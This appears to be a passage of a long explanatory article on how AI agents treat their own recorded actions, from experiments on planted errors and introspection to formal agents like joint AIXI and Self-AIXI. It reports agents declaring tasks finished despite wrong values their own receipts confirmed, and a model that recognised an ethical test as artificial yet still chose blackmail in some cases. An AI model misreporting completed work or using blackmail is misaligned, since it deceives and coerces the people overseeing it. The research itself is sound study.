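| Error rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

The last two histories contain the same correct value. If a model only copied values from its history, the rewritten version should have helped. Instead, it did worse than leaving the error alone, possibly because a model that reads its action as completed does not go back and fix it. Pakhomov and colleagues caution that the two edits also differ in other ways, since the note came from a user and left the wrong value visible.

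A second experiment also varied whether the agent's action had taken effect. An agent working with simulated apps had tried to change a database, and its history contained a receipt reporting either success or failure. When the change was missing from the database, the agent completed 28% of tasks with a success receipt and 45% with a failure receipt. When the change was there, it completed 49% with a success receipt and 38% with a failure receipt. The record of an action is therefore useful evidence about the world only when it is accurate.

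The experiments show that recent models still rely heavily on the actions recorded under the assistant's label, but neither replicates the planted-error study, because most of the models were continuing another model's history. The problem also arises without any editing. In the runs that supplied the grid situations, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished, and in 393 of these the grid held a wrong value that the agent's own receipt had confirmed.

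### Changing the label on a mistake

If a model identifies its own text by role tags, changing the tag should change how the model treats the text. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. They then repeated the test, adding an exact copy of the claim in a user message, a tool result or a block labelled as memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and problem type, with 30 trials for each condition.

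In 10 of the 12 combinations, the most effective outside label raised the rate at which models explicitly rejected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B never rejected a wrong sum in its own reasoning but rejected 87% of wrong sums in the memory block. The two combinations with no significant change already had high correction rates, 67% and 77%.

The researchers wrote these mistakes themselves, so the models treated the text as their own only because of its label and position. The outside conditions also repeated the claim just before the request to check, which would make it easier to notice. To measure the effect of this repetition, Chen and colleagues put the copy in plain brackets without a role tag. In the one model they tested this way, the bracketed copy accounted for part of the improvement and the role tag for the rest.

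A model can fail to reject a claim without believing it. The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake, so the new label exposed more errors but didn't make the final answers more accurate. Chen and colleagues also cite evidence that most models trained to follow instructions favour a user's claim over a conflicting one from the assistant. The models may be more inclined to leave their own text unexamined than to trust it.

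### Disowning an inserted word

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested the other possible mark of ownership, the internal state. In this 2025 experiment from the AI company Anthropic, a researcher shows a Claude model a sentence and asks for the word that comes to mind. The researcher then fills in the model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asks whether the model meant to say it. Claude models usually reply that it was an accident.

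A model could reach that reply by rereading the conversation and working out that "bread" makes no sense, or by consulting what it had been about to say. To find out which, Lindsey changed the model's internal state without changing the text. He recorded the network's activity when a prompt asked about bread and subtracted its average activity for other words, which left a pattern that roughly represents bread. He then added this pattern to the network's activity while the model read the sentence, before its answer.

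The model now accepted "bread" as intentional more often, and made up a reason for it. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the pattern for the inserted word had a larger effect than a pattern for an unrelated word. Adding the pattern after the inserted answer had no similar effect. The models were therefore using their earlier internal state to some extent when they judged whether a word was theirs. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and appeared only when Lindsey added the pattern in certain layers slightly past the middle of the network.

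The success rate of about 20% in the same work comes from a different test, in which Lindsey told the model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. That rate is how often Opus 4.1, at the best settings, noticed and correctly named the injected concept. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect an injected thought.

Lindsey stresses that these abilities are unreliable and that the tests use an artificial situation the models never encountered in training. He used only one or a few prompts for each experiment, and an injected pattern may carry meanings besides the intended one. The model could also produce the inserted-word result simply by comparing the word in the text with its earlier prediction, without any general knowledge of what it had written.

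Most follow-up research concerns the injected-thought test, not the inserted word. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) lists several replications in open-weight models and describes a study in which a little extra training raised detection to as much as 95.5% and correct naming to 71.2%, with no false alarms. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that two large open-weight models could often detect that something unusual had happened without identifying what it was. Their most common wrong guess was "apple". A model may therefore detect that a word is out of place and still give an unreliable account of where it came from.

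### An agent that misread its own summary

Waites describes a case where even the text that might have clashed was gone. When a conversation grows longer than a model can read, the software replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. While testing such a system in March 2026, Waites set it to compact after a single message and then asked the agent whether it had experienced compaction.

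The agent correctly explained what compaction was and said it hadn't happened yet. When asked whether its context contained a summary, it said yes and described the contents accurately. When Waites asked how the summary had got there, the agent said the system had provided it as a briefing at the start of the conversation, and it stuck to this explanation when he pressed it.

This is an anecdote about one agent, but the cause is easy to follow. To recognise that the summary was a replacement, the agent needed a record of the conversation before and after the change, but compaction had deleted the earlier part. Its answer was partly right, because the software had supplied the summary, which another language model had written. Waites added a line to the context that counted the number of compactions, and the agent then answered correctly. The counter gave the agent the missing fact as an ordinary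 observation, so it did not need to introspect.

### Prediction all the way down, or a boundary in the software

The July 2026 essay *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* explains how these agents act in terms of self-prediction. On this view, a language model does not maximise a goal. Each token is a claim about which continuation of the world is most coherent, and the surrounding software helps to make some of those claims true. The essay defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the predictor holds it. For example, "I will pick up the glass" is an action if believing it leads the agent to pick up the glass. A goal is an outcome that the agent expects and that depends on its actions, such as no longer being thirsty.

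The essay's main example is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often recognised that an ethical test was artificial and still behaved badly in about a quarter of those cases. If the model had a stable preference for behaving well, or for appearing to, recognising the test should have made it behave better. The essay argues that the model instead chose what best fitted the scenario, and that blackmail fits a story about an AI with blackmail material. This reading is plausible, but a model that had learned to treat such tests as puzzles to win might behave the same way.

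One commenter objected that an agent with limited computing power can't predict itself completely. At some depth, the benefit of another round of self-modelling no longer justifies the computation, so some inconsistency between the agent's predictions and its actions is the best it can do. It would then need a way to estimate, with little computation, what it will do and how well that will turn out, much like the critic in an actor-critic method. The commenter concluded that replacing rewards with predictions doesn't avoid the difficulties of reinforcement learning. The essay also acknowledges that defining a goal as an expected outcome excludes cases such as a young athlete who works for years towards an Olympic medal she thinks she probably won't win. It suggests adding a persistent bias towards certain beliefs, but offers no mathematical model of it.

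In the bandit example, an agent that learns only to predict its own actions acquires arbitrary habits, so something else, either human text or rewards, must determine which actions it learns to predict. After reinforcement learning, a language model still produces probabilities, but rewards have shaped them. Calling these probabilities predictions describes how the model chooses a continuation but doesn't explain why it assigns some continuations higher probabilities than others.

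*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, from April 2026, locates much of an agent's control outside the model. It divides the agent into a learned core (the language model) and a runtime (the software around it). The runtime writes the prompts, stores the memory, runs the tools, and controls what the core may do and when to retry or stop. Information about any of this reaches the core only if the runtime puts it into text. The title refers to Descartes's division between mind and body, but the paper uses the term only for an engineering division.

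A core trained entirely by reinforcement learning is still separate from the runtime if the runtime keeps the memory and decides when to stop. This separation lets developers log every command, restrict the tools and test each part. It also makes agents sensitive to small changes in the wording of prompts or the format of memory, and limits the core and runtime to communicating through a narrow channel of text. Developers can keep the separation and leave decisions to people, or weaken it by training the core to manage its own memory and recover from its own errors. Agents trained this way may cope better with unexpected events, but their decisions would be harder to inspect.

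Where one draws the agent's boundary determines what counts as its output. If the agent is only the core, the summary in Waites's test was an observation, and the agent's explanation was close to correct. If the agent includes the runtime, the summary was its own output, which it mistook for a message from outside.

The boundary also affects the essay's definition of an action. Suppose a core writes a command to delete a file. If the runtime executes it, the prediction "I will delete the file" comes true because the core made it. If the runtime blocks it, the prediction is false, and the core can find out only if the runtime reports the refusal. A model that predicts its own behaviour well therefore also has to predict what the software that carries out its commands will do.

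## Joint AIXI, which predicts its actions and percepts with one model

Wyeth and Hutter study the merger of actions and percepts in an ideal agent that, unlike language-model agents, has unlimited computing power. This agent, joint AIXI, applies Solomonoff induction to the whole history, including its own actions. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) recalls that he was once convinced this simple change was a brilliant way to put AIXI inside its world. He now considers joint AIXI a worse theory of intelligence because it complicates planning and gives up AIXI's guarantees about learning.

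The joint mixture, written ρ here, covers complete histories:

ρ(a₁e₁ … aₙeₙ) = Σ w(ν) × ν(a₁e₁ … aₙeₙ)

Each hypothesis ν gives probabilities for both actions and percepts, so a single program can describe an agent, its world and any hidden connection between them. For planning, Wyeth and Hutter turn the mixture into an environment model by dropping its action factors:

ρ(e₁ … eₙ ‖ a₁ … aₙ) = ∏ₜ ρ(eₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

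Joint AIXI puts this derived environment into AIXI's planning formula and takes the action with the highest expected reward. On the four questions, it records its actions, predicts them, counts them as evidence, and chooses them by maximising expected reward. Its prediction of its next action does not directly influence what it does.

### How considering an action changes the forecast

Dropping the action factors doesn't remove the influence of the actions, because the joint model still updates its weights on each action before it predicts the percept. Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses, A and B. Under A, the agent takes action 1 with probability 0.9, and that action earns a reward of 1. Under B, it takes action 1 with probability 0.1, and the action earns nothing. An environment model leaves the weights equal and expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 from action 1. The joint model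 first updates on the action:

w(A | action 1) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

It therefore expects a reward of 0.9. The planner repeats this calculation for every action it considers, so the weights shift before the agent acts.

The shift can change the decision. If action 2 gives a reward of 0.6 under both hypotheses, an agent with the environment model takes action 2, while joint AIXI takes action 1. Joint AIXI would be right if some hidden cause made it more likely to take action 1 in worlds where that action is rewarded. But if joint AIXI takes action 1 only because the planning formula favours that action, it would do so under both hypotheses, and its true expected reward is 0.5. Both hypotheses are then wrong about the agent, as in the thermostat example.

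The effect disappears if the model keeps independent hypotheses about the agent's policy and its environment. Wyeth and Hutter show that the derived environment is then AIXI's own mixture up to a constant factor. Joint AIXI doesn't assume this independence.

### Updating on an action, on a policy, or on neither

Wyeth and Hutter say that joint AIXI follows a kind of sequential action-evidential decision theory. The term comes from Everitt and colleagues, who extended evidential and causal decision theory to agents that act many times. They found two natural versions of the evidential theory and only one of the causal theory. When an agent considers its next action, the three differ in what they let it believe about the hidden state s:

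- Action-evidential: P(s | hₜ, aₜ), which updates on the next action.
- Policy-evidential: P(s | hₜ, πₜ), which updates on everything the agent would do for the rest of its life, including in situations that never arise.
- Causal: P(s | hₜ), which updates on neither.

Interventions provide no evidence about hidden facts, so the causal theory doesn't split. Fixing the whole policy gives the same forecast of the next percept as fixing only the next action.

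The two evidential theories can disagree in a longer version of the kitten problem. The agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. If it doesn't, it may later meet a kitten. Suppose half of all agents are infected, and half of those who skip the doctor meet a kitten. Infected agents pet a kitten they meet 80% of the time, and healthy agents 20% of the time. When deciding about the doctor, an action-evidential agent believes it has a 50% chance of infection. A policy-evidential agent also considers that it would not pet a kitten if it met one. Of the agents who skip the doctor, 60% of the infected and 90% of the healthy end up not petting a kitten, so its estimate falls to 40% before it has met any. In Everitt and colleagues' version of the problem, this kind of update is enough to make the policy-evidential agent skip the doctor.

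They also tested variations of Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take just that box and leave a second one containing $1,000. Evidential agents take one box, while causal agents take both because the prediction has already been made. In one variation, the agent can first pay $300,000 for a contract that charges it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. In another, it can look inside the closed box before choosing.

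| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitten with a doctor | Sees the doctor, wouldn't pet | Skips the doctor, wouldn't pet | Sees the doctor, would pet |
| Newcomb with a contract | Doesn't sign, takes one box | Doesn't sign, takes one box | Signs, takes one box |
| Newcomb with a look inside | Doesn't look, takes one box | Doesn't look, takes one box | Doesn't mind looking, takes both |

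The causal agent signs only if it can sign before the prediction, when the contract can still affect what the predictor expects. The evidential agents refuse to look because they would take both boxes once they knew what was inside. Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much utility its agent gets. They conclude that neither theory is the final answer, since causal agents do worse in the Newcomb problems and evidential agents do worse in the kitten problem.

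All three theories count past actions as evidence. The causal agent doesn't treat the action it is considering as evidence, but it does at the next step, when that action is part of the history. On the five-lever machine, its confidence in a lever that had just failed would therefore rise from 20% to 33%, as it does with ordinary conditioning. This update is sound if the agent's model describes the agent accurately, as Everitt and colleagues assume. An agent with a wrong model of itself needs the stronger rule of Ortega and colleagues, under which past actions never count as evidence.

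### A world that copies every action

Wyeth and Hutter test what the joint model can learn in a very simple world. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and its percept is a reward equal to the number it chose.

AIXI's own mixture learns this rule whatever the agent does. If the copying rule has an initial weight of 2^(−10), the mixture always gives the complete series of correct percepts a probability of at least 1/1,024. This probability is the product of the probabilities that the mixture gives the correct percept at each step. Each step where the correct percept gets a probability of one half or less at least halves the product, so there can be at most ten such steps.

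The joint model has no such guarantee. For some infinite sequences of actions, the probability it gives to the correct percept never settles at 1, however many times the rule has held. This follows from a theorem in Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*. The paper's motivation was classification, where a program has to predict the label of an image of a character. The labels may follow a simple rule even if nothing simple determines which images appear. In the copying world, the actions correspond to the images and the percepts to the labels.

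The problem arises because the weight of a joint hypothesis also depends on how well it predicts the actions. Suppose one hypothesis contains the copying rule but treats every action as a fair coin flip, while another lacks the rule but gives each action that occurs a probability of 0.9. After 20 actions, the second hypothesis has gained a factor of 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000, over the first from the actions alone. The copying hypothesis has to make up this loss by predicting the percepts better.

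If a computable process chose the actions, some program would describe both that process and the copying rule, and Solomonoff's theorem would guarantee that the mixture learned to predict the history. But joint AIXI chooses its actions by maximising over a mixture that no program can compute exactly, so its actions need not fit any of its hypotheses, and the grain of truth that the theorem requires is missing.

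Lattimore and colleagues construct a bad sequence from the predictor's own estimates. They choose a small threshold, 2^(−n), and add one symbol at a time. Whenever the estimated probability of the string with a particular next symbol exceeds the threshold, they add the other symbol. Each addition excludes at least 2^(−n) of the total probability, so the procedure must eventually stop. It stops when neither continuation of the string has an estimated probability above 2^(−n).

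The string itself is much more probable, because the procedure and n are a short description of it. For n = 20, ignoring constant factors, it has a probability of about 1/400, while its two continuations together have at most about 1/500,000. The rest of the string's probability comes from programs that produce it and then halt or run forever without producing another symbol. Solomonoff's mixture includes such programs, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Lattimore and colleagues join strings like this one for larger and larger n, then write every symbol twice, once as the action and once as the percept.

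The missing probability therefore goes to the history ending, not to the wrong percept. Lattimore and colleagues point out that the correct symbol's probability always stays above some positive constant, and that the mixture can still be used to pick that symbol. So the failure is narrower than an inability to notice the pattern. It could still affect a planner, which would count rewards after the expected end as zero and so undervalue plans whose rewards come late.

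The theorem also doesn't show that joint AIXI fails in practice, because an adversary who knows the predictor's estimates chooses the sequence. The best policy in the copying world is to choose 1 every time. An agent that did so would produce a computable history, and the joint model would learn the rule from it. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce a damaging sequence. They conjecture that the joint model sometimes predicts better than AIXI's mixture by an unlimited factor, since its actions can point it towards the right hypothesis. Meulemans and colleagues describe joint AIXI as an illustration of what can go wrong, not as a proposed design.

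### Assuming that the history continues

Normalisation corrects the mixture by removing the possibility that the sequence ends. It divides the probability of each next symbol by the total for all possible next symbols, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalised mixture eventually learns any computable rule that fixes some symbols in a sequence, even if the other symbols follow no rule. In the copying world, the probability it assigns to the correct percept approaches 1 for every sequence of actions. Wyeth and Hutter extend this result to every computable environment without randomness.

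The proof takes any program that breaks the rule and cuts off its output at the first violation, which turns the program into a description of one finite string. Such descriptions become negligible compared with all the programs that fit the history so far, so the probability of a violation shrinks to zero. Unlike the limit of ten poor predictions for AIXI's mixture, this result doesn't bound the number of errors.

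The positive result also doesn't cover environments with randomness, such as one that copies the action only 90% of the time. Lattimore and colleagues listed this case as an open problem in 2011, and Wyeth and Hutter thought in 2025 that the result was unlikely to extend to it. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves that the result extends to this case if the predictor has a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that lets programs consult predictors as powerful as themselves. The question remains open for the ordinary predictor.

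Kusum's proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that uses the true rule for percepts and the predictor's own probabilities for actions. The two predict actions equally well, so any difference between them must come from the percepts, and the usual argument limits the size of that difference. The reflective oracle ensures that the mixture contains this hypothesis. Without the oracle, the predictor's probabilities are not computable, so the ordinary joint mixture may contain no program that reproduces them.

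### Scoring joint hypotheses by their percepts

Joint AIXI builds its environment model by mixing joint hypotheses and then dropping the action factors. Wyeth and Hutter briefly describe an alternative that drops the action factors from each hypothesis before mixing, so that only percepts can change the weights. The resulting update has the same form as Ortega and Braun's control rule.

In the example with hypotheses A and B, considering action 1 leaves both weights at 50%, and the expected reward is 0.5. In the copying world, a rival gains nothing by predicting the actions well.

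Wyeth and Hutter show that this mixture dominates both AIXI's mixture and joint AIXI's derived environment, meaning that for every sequence of actions, it assigns any series of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that either of the others assigns. Its total prediction error can therefore exceed theirs by at most a constant, and it learns the copying rule with the same kind of guarantee as AIXI. They call this definition arguably more natural than their own, but they don't analyse an agent that uses it. The definition would also need to handle hypotheses that give the action zero probability, since ν(eₜ | hₜ, aₜ) is then undefined.

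An agent that planned with this mixture would still choose differently from the control rule, because it would maximise expected reward and ignore what its hypotheses predict about its actions.

The updates also differ in what they treat as an intervention. Ortega and colleagues start from a causal diagram and treat the action as an intervention with respect to every hidden fact in it. The percept-scored mixture prevents an action from changing the weights of hypotheses, but it still conditions on the action within each hypothesis.

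For example, in the prize-or-frog game, suppose the mixture describes the expert's recorded games with two equally weighted programs, one for each location of the prize, and in each program the expert almost always opens the right box. Choosing box 1 leaves both programs at 50%, so the mixture predicts the prize with probability 1/2, as Ortega and colleagues do. If instead a single program places the prize at random and then has the expert almost always open the right box, the recorded games have the same probabilities, but once the model has chosen a box, it predicts the prize with near certainty. The two updates therefore agree only when the mixture has separate hypotheses for the possible values of every hidden fact that influences the action.

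Everitt and colleagues found a similar dependence in causal decision theory. Moving uncertainty from the hidden state into the randomness of the environment can change what a causal agent does, even if the probabilities of actions and percepts stay the same. Evidential agents are unaffected. Everitt and colleagues leave open how a designer should decide what belongs in the hidden state.

A mixture of all programs contains both descriptions of the game, and percepts can correct its weights. The single program gives almost no probability to finding a frog, so finding one nearly eliminates that program. Percepts can also provide evidence that the agent's choices carry information, if they do. Suppose the agent's choice finds the prize 90% of the time under one hypothesis and 50% under another, and the two start out equally likely. After ten rounds with nine prizes, the first has a weight of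 about 98%. AIXI's mixture could also learn to expect a prize 90% of the time, because in one of its environments the agent finds a prize nine times in ten whichever box it opens. Wyeth and Hutter describe the percept-scored mixture as giving some weight to both evidential and causal reasoning, but updating those weights by causal standards.

### An agent with no boundary

Joint AIXI still keeps actions and percepts in separate places in the history, and the agent chooses its actions from outside its model. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove this boundary in two steps. The environment can read or change the memory of their space-embedded agent. For their space-time-embedded agent, the environment also performs all of the computation.

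*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that the environment may produce a new agent, both the program and the hardware that runs it, at every step. The history is then a series of agents, π₁π₂π₃…, instead of alternating actions and percepts. Whatever the agent has learned or done appears as a change in the agent itself. The best agent is the initial program, up to some maximum length, whose series of successors has the highest expected utility.

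To calculate this, a designer needs the probability that the environment will turn one agent into the next. Orseau and Ring admit that we know very little about these probabilities, since they describe the universe we live in. The framework makes no assumptions about what the agent observes, so it doesn't specify how to learn them. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the framework seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

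## Self-AIXI and planning around one's own predicted actions

Joint AIXI predicts its next action but ignores the prediction when planning, because its planning formula maximises over actions at every later step. Like AIXI, it assumes that it will choose well each time. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent, Self-AIXI, that uses such predictions to plan. It maximises only over its next action and predicts all the later ones from a learned model of its own behaviour.

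### One choice, then predictions

Self-AIXI has two mixtures, one over environments ν and one over policies π that it might itself be following:

ξ(eₜ | hₜ, aₜ) = Σ w(ν | hₜ) × ν(eₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

ζ(aₜ | hₜ) = Σ ω(π | hₜ) × π(aₜ | hₜ)

Self-AIXI updates the weights w only on percepts and the weights ω only on actions. On the four questions, it records its actions, predicts them, chooses them by maximising, and counts them as evidence about its own habits but not about the world.

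AIXI and Self-AIXI can share one formula for the value Q of an action. It uses a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count for less:

Q(h, a) = Σ ξ(e | h, a) × (r + γ × V(hae))

The sum runs over the possible percepts e, r is the reward in each, and V(hae) is the value of the situation that follows. The agents differ only in V:

AIXI: V(h) = max Q(h, a)

Self-AIXI: V(h) = Σ ζ(a | h) × Q(h, a)

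Suppose a later choice offers 10 points or nothing, and the self-model gives each option a probability of 1/2. AIXI values reaching that choice at 10, and Self-AIXI values it at 5. But if Self-AIXI gets there, the choice is its next action, so it takes the 10 points. The self-model is updated on that action and gives the 10-point option a higher probability next time. With the counting rule from the Pólya urn, that probability would be 0.9 after eight such choices, and Self-AIXI would value reaching the choice at 9.

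In the bandit example, an agent that trained on actions sampled from its own predictions learned nothing on average. Self-AIXI's self-model can learn from the agent's actions because Self-AIXI picks the action with the highest estimated value instead of sampling one, and that action is always worth at least as much as the predicted average. Each choice is a small improvement on what the agent expected of itself, and the self-model then learns from it.

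Catt and colleagues took the idea from AlphaZero and MuZero, DeepMind's systems for chess, go and other games. In these systems, a network proposes promising moves, a search explores them and usually finds something better, and the network then trains to predict the move the search selected, so the next search starts from better proposals. The network thus learns to predict the results of the system's own planning, which saves repeating the work. Self-AIXI takes this to the extreme by searching only one move ahead and relying on a self-model to predict its later actions.

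In a small experiment, Catt and colleagues compared approximations of the two agents on five simple games. The version with a self-model did better on three games and about the same on the other two. In a maze, for example, it scored 1.08 per step, compared with −1.0 for the other version. But both versions still simulated 500 possible futures before each move, one using random moves and the other using the moves its self-model predicted. The results, from one run per game, suggest that simulating futures with a self-model works better than simulating them with random moves, but the experiment didn't test planning one step ahead.

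### What the convergence proof assumes

The main theorem is that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI, on average over the histories that Self-AIXI produces. It needs three assumptions:

- The true environment is among the environments in ξ.
- Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies in ζ.
- The policy is "sensible off-policy", a condition that Wyeth calls "reasonable off-policy".

By the second assumption, the self-model learns to predict the agent's actions. Once it does, the value of the best next action exceeds the value the agent expected by less than some small number β, so the agent can gain almost nothing by changing a single action and afterwards behaving as it predicts. A standard argument extends this result to near-optimal behaviour overall, but it requires correct values for actions the agent doesn't take, and the self-model has learned only from actions the agent does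 take.

The third assumption fills this gap. The shortfall after a history is the difference between the best value still achievable and the value the agent expects from its predicted behaviour. The assumption requires the average shortfall after any available action to be at most 1 + α times the average shortfall after the action the agent takes, where 1 + α is less than 1/γ. For γ = 0.9, this means at most about 11% larger. The agent's overall shortfall is then less than β/(1 − γ(1 + α)), which is about 18β if γ is 0.9 and 1 + α is 1.05.

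Catt and colleagues conjectured that this condition holds except in some exotic classes of environment. Wyeth objects that the condition is hard to interpret and essentially assumes the conclusion.

### Sink or swim

In Wyeth's example, suggested by a reader known as Diffractor, an agent on an island wants to reach another island nearby. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. The best plan is to jump in and swim.

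Suppose staying is worth 0, swimming across 10 and drowning −100. AIXI assumes that it will take the best action in the water, so it values jumping at 10 (ignoring the discount) and jumps. Self-AIXI multiplies each outcome by the probability q that it will swim:

10 × q − 100 × (1 − q) > 0, so q > 100/110 ≈ 0.91

If the agent assigns only a 0.9 probability to swimming once it jumps, jumping has an expected value of −1, so it stays ashore. But if it were in the water, it would swim, because swimming is worth 10 and sinking −100. Its doubt is mistaken, but it gets no evidence of this while it stays ashore. The policies "stay, but swim if in the water" and "stay, but sink if in the water" predict every action it takes equally well, so their relative weights never change, even though the first is its true policy.

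The same numbers show the problem with the third assumption. Let γ be 0.9 and let the jump take one step. On the island, the best available value is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and an agent that expects to stay there forever expects 0, so its shortfall is 9. In the water, the best value is 10 and the agent expects 110q − 100, so its shortfall is 110 × (1 − q). The assumption requires this to be less than 9/0.9 = 10, so q must exceed 100/110. The agent needs exactly this much trust to jump, so Wyeth's complaint is justified in this case.

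The card game that Douglas and colleagues used to study retraining has the same trap. With a self-model based on the random players, Self-AIXI would open with a heart every time and might never find out that it would have followed a diamond with two more. The retrained model escaped because it sampled its moves, so it still sometimes opened with a diamond.

However, there is a reasonable case for the original conjecture. An agent that has made thousands of sensible choices elsewhere could expect to make one in the water too. "I take the best available action" is a shorter program than "I take the best available action, except in water, where I sink", so a mixture that gives more weight to simpler programs should give more weight to the first.

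Meulemans and colleagues disprove the conjecture by using the fact that which program is shortest depends on the programming language. They design a language in which the shortest codes all belong to differently written copies of one policy, which always chooses "up". Ten copies with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on are enough to make up 99.9% of the total weight. The language also makes the agent nearly certain that it would return to "up" after a run of "down". They then construct a simple environment in which Self-AIXI never comes to match AIXI, even though its hypotheses include both the true environment and its own policy.

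The proof also covers agents that maximise over any fixed number of their next actions. Two would be enough for the island, but for any fixed number, some problems require a longer sequence of choices. Meulemans and colleagues get a positive result without the third assumption for agents whose planning depth keeps growing. The counterexample depends on a very unusual language, and a more ordinary one might avoid the problem in most environments. But the island problem can arise without a special language if the self-model has too little confidence about a situation the agent has never been in.

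Random exploration would help, because an agent that occasionally jumped into the water by chance would see itself swim and learn to expect this. That works if the agent can recover from bad experiments, but if it also acts at random in the water, it will sometimes sink.

### Whether considering the jump is evidence about oneself

When Self-AIXI estimates the value of jumping into water, it can predict its later actions with its current self-model, or it can first update that model as if it had already jumped. Suppose it gives equal weight to the hypotheses that it is a confident swimmer, who would jump with probability 0.9 and always swim, and that it is a panicker, who would jump with probability 0.05 and always sink.

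Without the update, the agent gives the swimmer a weight of 50%, so the jump is worth −45 and the agent stays. With the update, the swimmer's weight rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05), or about 95%, so the jump is worth about 4 and the agent jumps. If the probabilities were reversed, so that the panicker usually jumped, the same update would lower the swimmer's weight to about 5%.

The published definition of Self-AIXI is inconsistent on this point. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, note that one formula in the definition leaves out the update, which would make Self-AIXI a kind of one-step causal decision theorist. They think this was a slip and that Catt and colleagues meant Self-AIXI to be evidential. Even if an agent has separate mixtures for itself and the world, its designer still has to decide whether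 it should condition on an action, and so treat the action as evidence about its own hidden character, or treat the action as an intervention.

### The irradiated room

The agent on the island was wrong to doubt itself, but Wyeth also gives an example, suggested by Samuel Alexander, where doubt is right. A robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster site where some rooms contain enough radiation to flip bits in its computer and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into such a room, each time planning to behave properly.

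Suppose the payoffs are the same as on the island: 0 for staying out, 10 for cleaning the room and −100 for doing something destructive. Radiation makes the robot behave destructively in 30% of its visits, so entering is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23 on average.

| | Probability of acting well | AIXI | Agent that predicts itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island | 1, but self-model predicts 0.9 | Jumps and gets 10 | Stays and gets 0 |
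| Irradiated room | 0.7, and self-model learns this | Enters and averages −23 | Learns to stay out and gets 0 |

AIXI's trouble in the room depends on what its history contains. If the history records the destructive action that the robot carried out, AIXI correctly learns that destructive actions have bad results and plans not to take one next time. But it has no model of its own actions, so it can't learn that they tend to go wrong in this room. An agent with a self-model can learn this, and once its predicted probability of acting well falls below 100/110, the robot stays out.

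Wyeth and Hutter propose a different remedy, which Wyeth now calls hardened AIXI. At each step, this agent recalculates the actions it meant to take and records those in its history. The radiation then looks like part of the environment, where choosing to clean sometimes leads to destruction, and AIXI's environment model can learn that.

The two remedies differ if the corruption is systematic. If a fault always swaps "left" and "right", hardened AIXI can learn to choose "left" when it wants to go right. An agent that predicts its executed actions instead chooses "right" and goes left. Wyeth accepts this because, in Wyeth's view, a decision theory should determine which action the agent wants to happen if it has control.

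Wyeth developed the radiation example from an older one by Soares, in which a box of prizes destroys itself if it detects too much heat from the agent's computing. Wyeth doesn't think Soares's example defeats AIXI, because an approximation of AIXI that controlled which computations it ran could learn that some of them lead to lost prizes, as it would learn any other regularity. The difficulty arises only when the damage changes the agent's decisions.

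The robot and the swimmer show a conflict in the design. Planning several actions ahead would get the agent off the island, because the agent would treat swimming as its own choice. But treating later actions as its own choices also sends AIXI back into the irradiated room. An agent can learn only from experience which of its later actions it controls, and on the island it avoids that experience.

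### Predicting an agent as powerful as oneself

The proof's second assumption, that Self-AIXI's policy is among those in its self-model ζ, is also hard to satisfy. If ζ covers all computable policies, Self-AIXI's own policy needn't be one of them, for the same reason that joint AIXI lacks a grain of truth. Adding it by hand doesn't work directly, because that changes ζ, which changes the policy.

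Reflective oracles avoid this circularity. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions of the form "Does this program, given this input, produce this symbol with probability above p?" The program may itself consult the oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) used such oracles to build agents that can reason about equally powerful agents.

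Self-reference seems to make this impossible. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will print A with probability above 1/2, then print B if the answer is yes and A if the answer is no. Either answer would be wrong.

The solution is to let the oracle answer at random, but only when the true probability is exactly p. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints A half the time, so the true probability is exactly 1/2 and the random answer is allowed. No other rate works. If the oracle answered yes 30% of the time, for example, the program would print A 70% of the time, and the oracle would have to answer yes every time. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is an oracle whose answers are consistent in this way for all programs at once.

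An agent with access to the oracle can find the probability of any prediction by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie. Ten questions narrow it to within a thousandth. If a program might run forever without printing anything, the oracle distributes the missing probability among the possible symbols, so the agent avoids the loss of probability that caused trouble for joint AIXI.

Wyeth and colleagues apply this to Self-AIXI. If both mixtures cover every program that can consult the oracle, Self-AIXI is itself such a program, so its self-model includes its own policy. It must sometimes choose at random, because no finite number of questions can establish that two actions have exactly the same value. The grain of truth property also holds when the world contains other agents of the same kind. Leike (2016) proved the corresponding result for Bayesian agents that plan in the usual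 way in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*.

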